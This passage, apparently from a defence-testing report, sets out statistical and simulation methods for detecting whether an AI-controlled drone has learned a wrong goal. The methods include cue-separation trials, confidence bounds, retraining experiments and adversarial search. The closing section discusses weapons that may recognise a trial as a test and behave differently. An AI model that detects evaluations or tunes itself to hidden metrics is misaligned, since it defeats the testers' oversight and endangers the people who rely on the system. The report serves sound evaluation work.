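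Testers should instead estimate how often the second marker appears in systems that already show the first. Suppose it appears in 95% of those with a wrong goal and 70% of the others. The second positive result then raises the probability of a wrong goal from 19% to only 24%. To estimate such figures, testers would need a collection of systems with known faults, including some they had deliberately trained to pursue a wrong goal. Building this collection in a simulator would be a good use of research money.

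Ruling out other causes is more effective than adding related markers. If bench tests and skill checks cut false positives from 20% to 2%, and wrong-goal systems still test positive 90% of the time, a positive result means a 70% chance of a wrong goal. Without those checks, even if the original marker appeared in every system with a wrong goal, that chance would rise only from 19% to 21%.

### What zero arrivals can show

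Suppose a drone makes 300 cue-separation flights and never finishes at the road's end. If its true rate of doing so were p, the probability of this clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If every flight is clean, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of flights, so 30 flights limit the rate only to about 10%, and limiting it to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

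The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the scenes are a fair sample of those the drone will meet. Thirty flights at each of ten sites are not 300 independent trials if the drone does nearly the same thing every time it visits a site. If it does exactly the same thing every time, the flights amount to only ten trials, and testers who see no failures can conclude only that the drone goes wrong at no more than about 26% of sites. Since a drone with a wrong goal behaves very consistently, testers should prefer new sites to repeat visits once they have measured the concentration.

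### Naming the candidate goals

Most of these metrics require a candidate goal, and testers can name one only if they know what always accompanied the target in training. A list of the combinations of feature values that never occurred in training would help. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes set difference combinatorial coverage, a measure that finds combinations that occur in one dataset but not in another.

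For example, the testers might record whether the vehicle is at the road's end or elsewhere, whether the weather is clear or wet, and whether it is day or dusk. Each of the three pairs of features has four possible combinations of values, making 12 in all. If the vehicle was always at the road's end in training, four of the 12 are missing, and all four include "elsewhere". This suggests that the system may have learned to aim for the road's end. But the method cannot reveal a feature that nobody recorded, such as the warning sign.

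Testers can find out which omissions matter by retraining the system. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a method called systematic inclusion/exclusion, which researchers developed for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery. They build a test set that covers all the conditions about equally. Then they train one model on every condition and each of the others on all but one, keeping the amount of data and the settings the same. They test each model on scenes with and without the condition missing from its training.

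The researchers repeated the experiment with 31 models that detect aircraft in satellite images. Leaving out certain image resolutions, landscapes or hours of the day significantly affected all three measures of accuracy. Leaving out a season affected only recall, the share of real aircraft that the model found. A randomly generated control feature had no significant effect.

The same design would suit the drone. The company could train one copy with vehicles parked everywhere and others with certain parking places missing, and the testers could record where each copy finished. Accuracy alone would show that the missing places mattered, but not that the drone had learned to go to the road's end.

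The number of models soon becomes unmanageable as testers add features or withhold combinations of them. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center suggests test designs that allow some aliasing, where two features appear together too often for anyone to separate their effects. This saves money, but it can recreate the original problem when testers are looking for a wrong goal. They can let rain and dusk coincide if necessary, but they should never let the vehicle coincide with the candidate goal.

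Retraining also requires the contractor's data and software. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary claims have already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers, and recommend that the Pentagon obtain rights to the decision software, the learning process and the data. Where the Pentagon lacks those rights, testers could ask for the list of missing combinations, which a contractor may be more willing to share than the data. The checklist reviews that Pomales and Charnetzki propose would be a good time to ask, because they take place before the team writes its test strategy.

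Testers should name candidate goals before the trials but keep them from the contractor. Porter and colleagues recommend that test metrics be redundant, hidden from developers and applied under varied conditions, so that a company cannot tune its system to them. If the contractor learns that the testers will park the vehicle halfway along the road, it can add that position to the training. The drone may then pass the test and still fly past a vehicle parked a quarter of the way along. A sealed list of candidate goals, dated before the first flight and opened afterwards, would prevent this and stop testers from inventing a goal to fit the results.

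### Using simulation to choose a few live flights

Weapons testers rarely get 300 live flights in 300 different places. Some tools already help them use simulation to decide which flights are worth making. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes one of these, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

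A test engineer specifies which parts of a scene RAPT may vary and how to score the result. RAPT runs some simulations and builds a rough statistical model of how the score depends on the scene. It then chooses new scenes that are far from those already tried and in which it predicts the results will vary most. Finally, it groups similar outcomes and returns pairs of neighbouring scenes with very different results. In the first scene of one such pair, an underwater vehicle collides with an obstacle. In the second, where the obstacle is in a slightly different place, the vehicle avoids it but gives up on reaching its destination.

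This could work well for detecting a wrong goal. Suppose RAPT varies the parking place along a 600-metre road and counts a flight as successful if the drone stops within 20 metres of the vehicle. A drone that always flies to the road's end will succeed when the vehicle is parked at 585 metres and fail when it is parked at 575. RAPT would probably return those two scenes, and the testers could repeat both in real flights. A colour-blind drone would produce the same boundary between success and failure, so they would still have to check the camera.

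A search can find only the failures that appear under the conditions it varies. In a study of sensor and navigation errors, Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenes and ran each ten times. They varied the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, but not the positions of the areas the vehicle had to survey. That was reasonable for studying noise, but if a learned system had memorised the location of the survey areas, the 400,000 runs would not have revealed it.

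Random variation also weakens the search. Mullins and colleagues tested the search on artificial systems with increasingly blurred boundaries between success and failure. When the blurring was severe, the search did no better than spreading samples evenly. This matters less for a drone with a stable wrong goal, which should produce a sharp boundary, than for one with an intermittent fault.

OpenSBT, an open-source tool, takes a similar approach to testing automated driving. Researchers working with the car parts maker DENSO have tried it on emergency braking in two simulators. *White paper* (2026), on adapting civilian research for defence, proposes using it to test drone navigation or target identification, searching for the jamming or spoofing that causes the most trouble instead of for collisions. To look for wrong goals, testers could have it search for the largest gap between the drone's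 result and a good pilot's. The white paper reports no results for drones, so this is only a plausible use.

A simulator can also hide the problem. If testers use the company's training simulator, every vehicle will be parked at the road's end, and even a million simulated flights won't show whether the drone is seeking the vehicle or the end of the road. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a similar problem with their mazes. When the original levels never separated the cheese from the corner, their search for difficult levels succeeded only when its edits could separate them. Testers therefore need a simulator in which they can move the target themselves, even if its graphics are worse.

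Testers can get more information from the live flights by logging continuous measures as well as success or failure, which is why Porter and colleagues recommend recording intermediate progress. For the drone, testers might log how much it slowed as it passed the vehicle and how far from the road's end it stopped. Ten records of the drone stopping within two metres of the road's end are more informative than ten entries that read "vehicle not found".

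Early service in the field could supply more trials. Porter and colleagues suggest certifying dangerous systems gradually, as hospitals do with junior doctors. The system first performs only its safest task, under supervision, and records what it would have done if allowed to do more. An armed drone could patrol without weapons and log the targets it would have attacked. Whenever a real vehicle stopped halfway along a road, the patrol would provide a cue-separation trial at almost no extra cost. But someone would have to record where the vehicle really was, and Porter and colleagues note that testers often fail to do this during long operational tests.

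### Opponents and updates

Passing tests in randomly chosen scenes offers little protection against an opponent who chooses the scene. If a drone seeks warning signs, an opponent who discovers this can put one wherever the drone would do the most harm. Testers should report both the average cue-separation share and the share for the worst scene they found. An average of 2% could come from a drone that goes wrong every time in one scene out of fifty and never in the others.

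Porter and colleagues also recommend measuring how quickly an opponent can learn to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. To test the drone this way, a team that has never seen the training data could look for a feature that lures the drone away, while the company tries to correct each weakness the team finds. The time each side needs would be a useful result even if nobody could turn it into a failure rate.

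A clean record for one version of the drone doesn't carry over to the next, so a company that retrained it every month would need 3,600 flights a year to keep the limit at 1%. Testers could run the full set in simulation and repeat perhaps 30 cue-separation flights live, but those 30 flights alone, if clean, would only bring the limit down to about 10%. For now, Porter and colleagues advise the Pentagon not to buy systems that keep learning during operations. They prefer to collect new experience and retrain in batches, with a test after each one.

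Testers also need the version of the model that runs on the drone. Engineers often shrink an AI model or convert it to another format to fit the weapon's hardware, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center warns that doing so can introduce defects. If the installed version behaves differently from the one in the simulator, part of the change in the cue-separation share may come from shrinking or converting the model.

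### Which metrics are ready

The cue-separation share is the best of the five and is ready to use. It needs no access to the drone's software, and testers can start by moving the target. A high share identifies conditions in which nobody should rely on the drone, though it does not prove that the drone has a wrong goal. The metric's main weakness is that a low share is evidence against only the candidate goals that testers thought to separate.

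Concentration is also ready to use, mainly for deciding what to investigate next. It requires little more than recording a finishing point in each log entry. If the failures are scattered, testers can look for intermittent faults before running cue-separation trials. If the failures end in one place, that place is an obvious candidate goal, which testers should then confirm with new flights.

The re-routing share is usable only in simulation for now, because live testers would struggle to build enough unfamiliar obstacles. A drone that can fly straight to the wrong place is already a problem, so detours matter more for systems that plan over long periods, such as software agents that help run a headquarters. Much of the testing for such systems can take place on simulated networks.

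Testers should also measure the slope across versions in simulation, where they can fly each version hundreds of times and limit one skill at a time. With the few live flights that most programmes can afford, sampling error would hide all but the largest changes. Companies retrain systems between versions, so a rising slope is a reason to investigate the new training but is not enough for a diagnosis.

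Testers can calculate agreement, and a low value is a serious warning, but it is not yet a metric because they cannot confirm that the weapon failed to recognise an unannounced trial as a test. A high value should therefore never count in a weapon's favour. For a simple drone, removing the range's marker posts for some flights takes little effort and is still worth doing.
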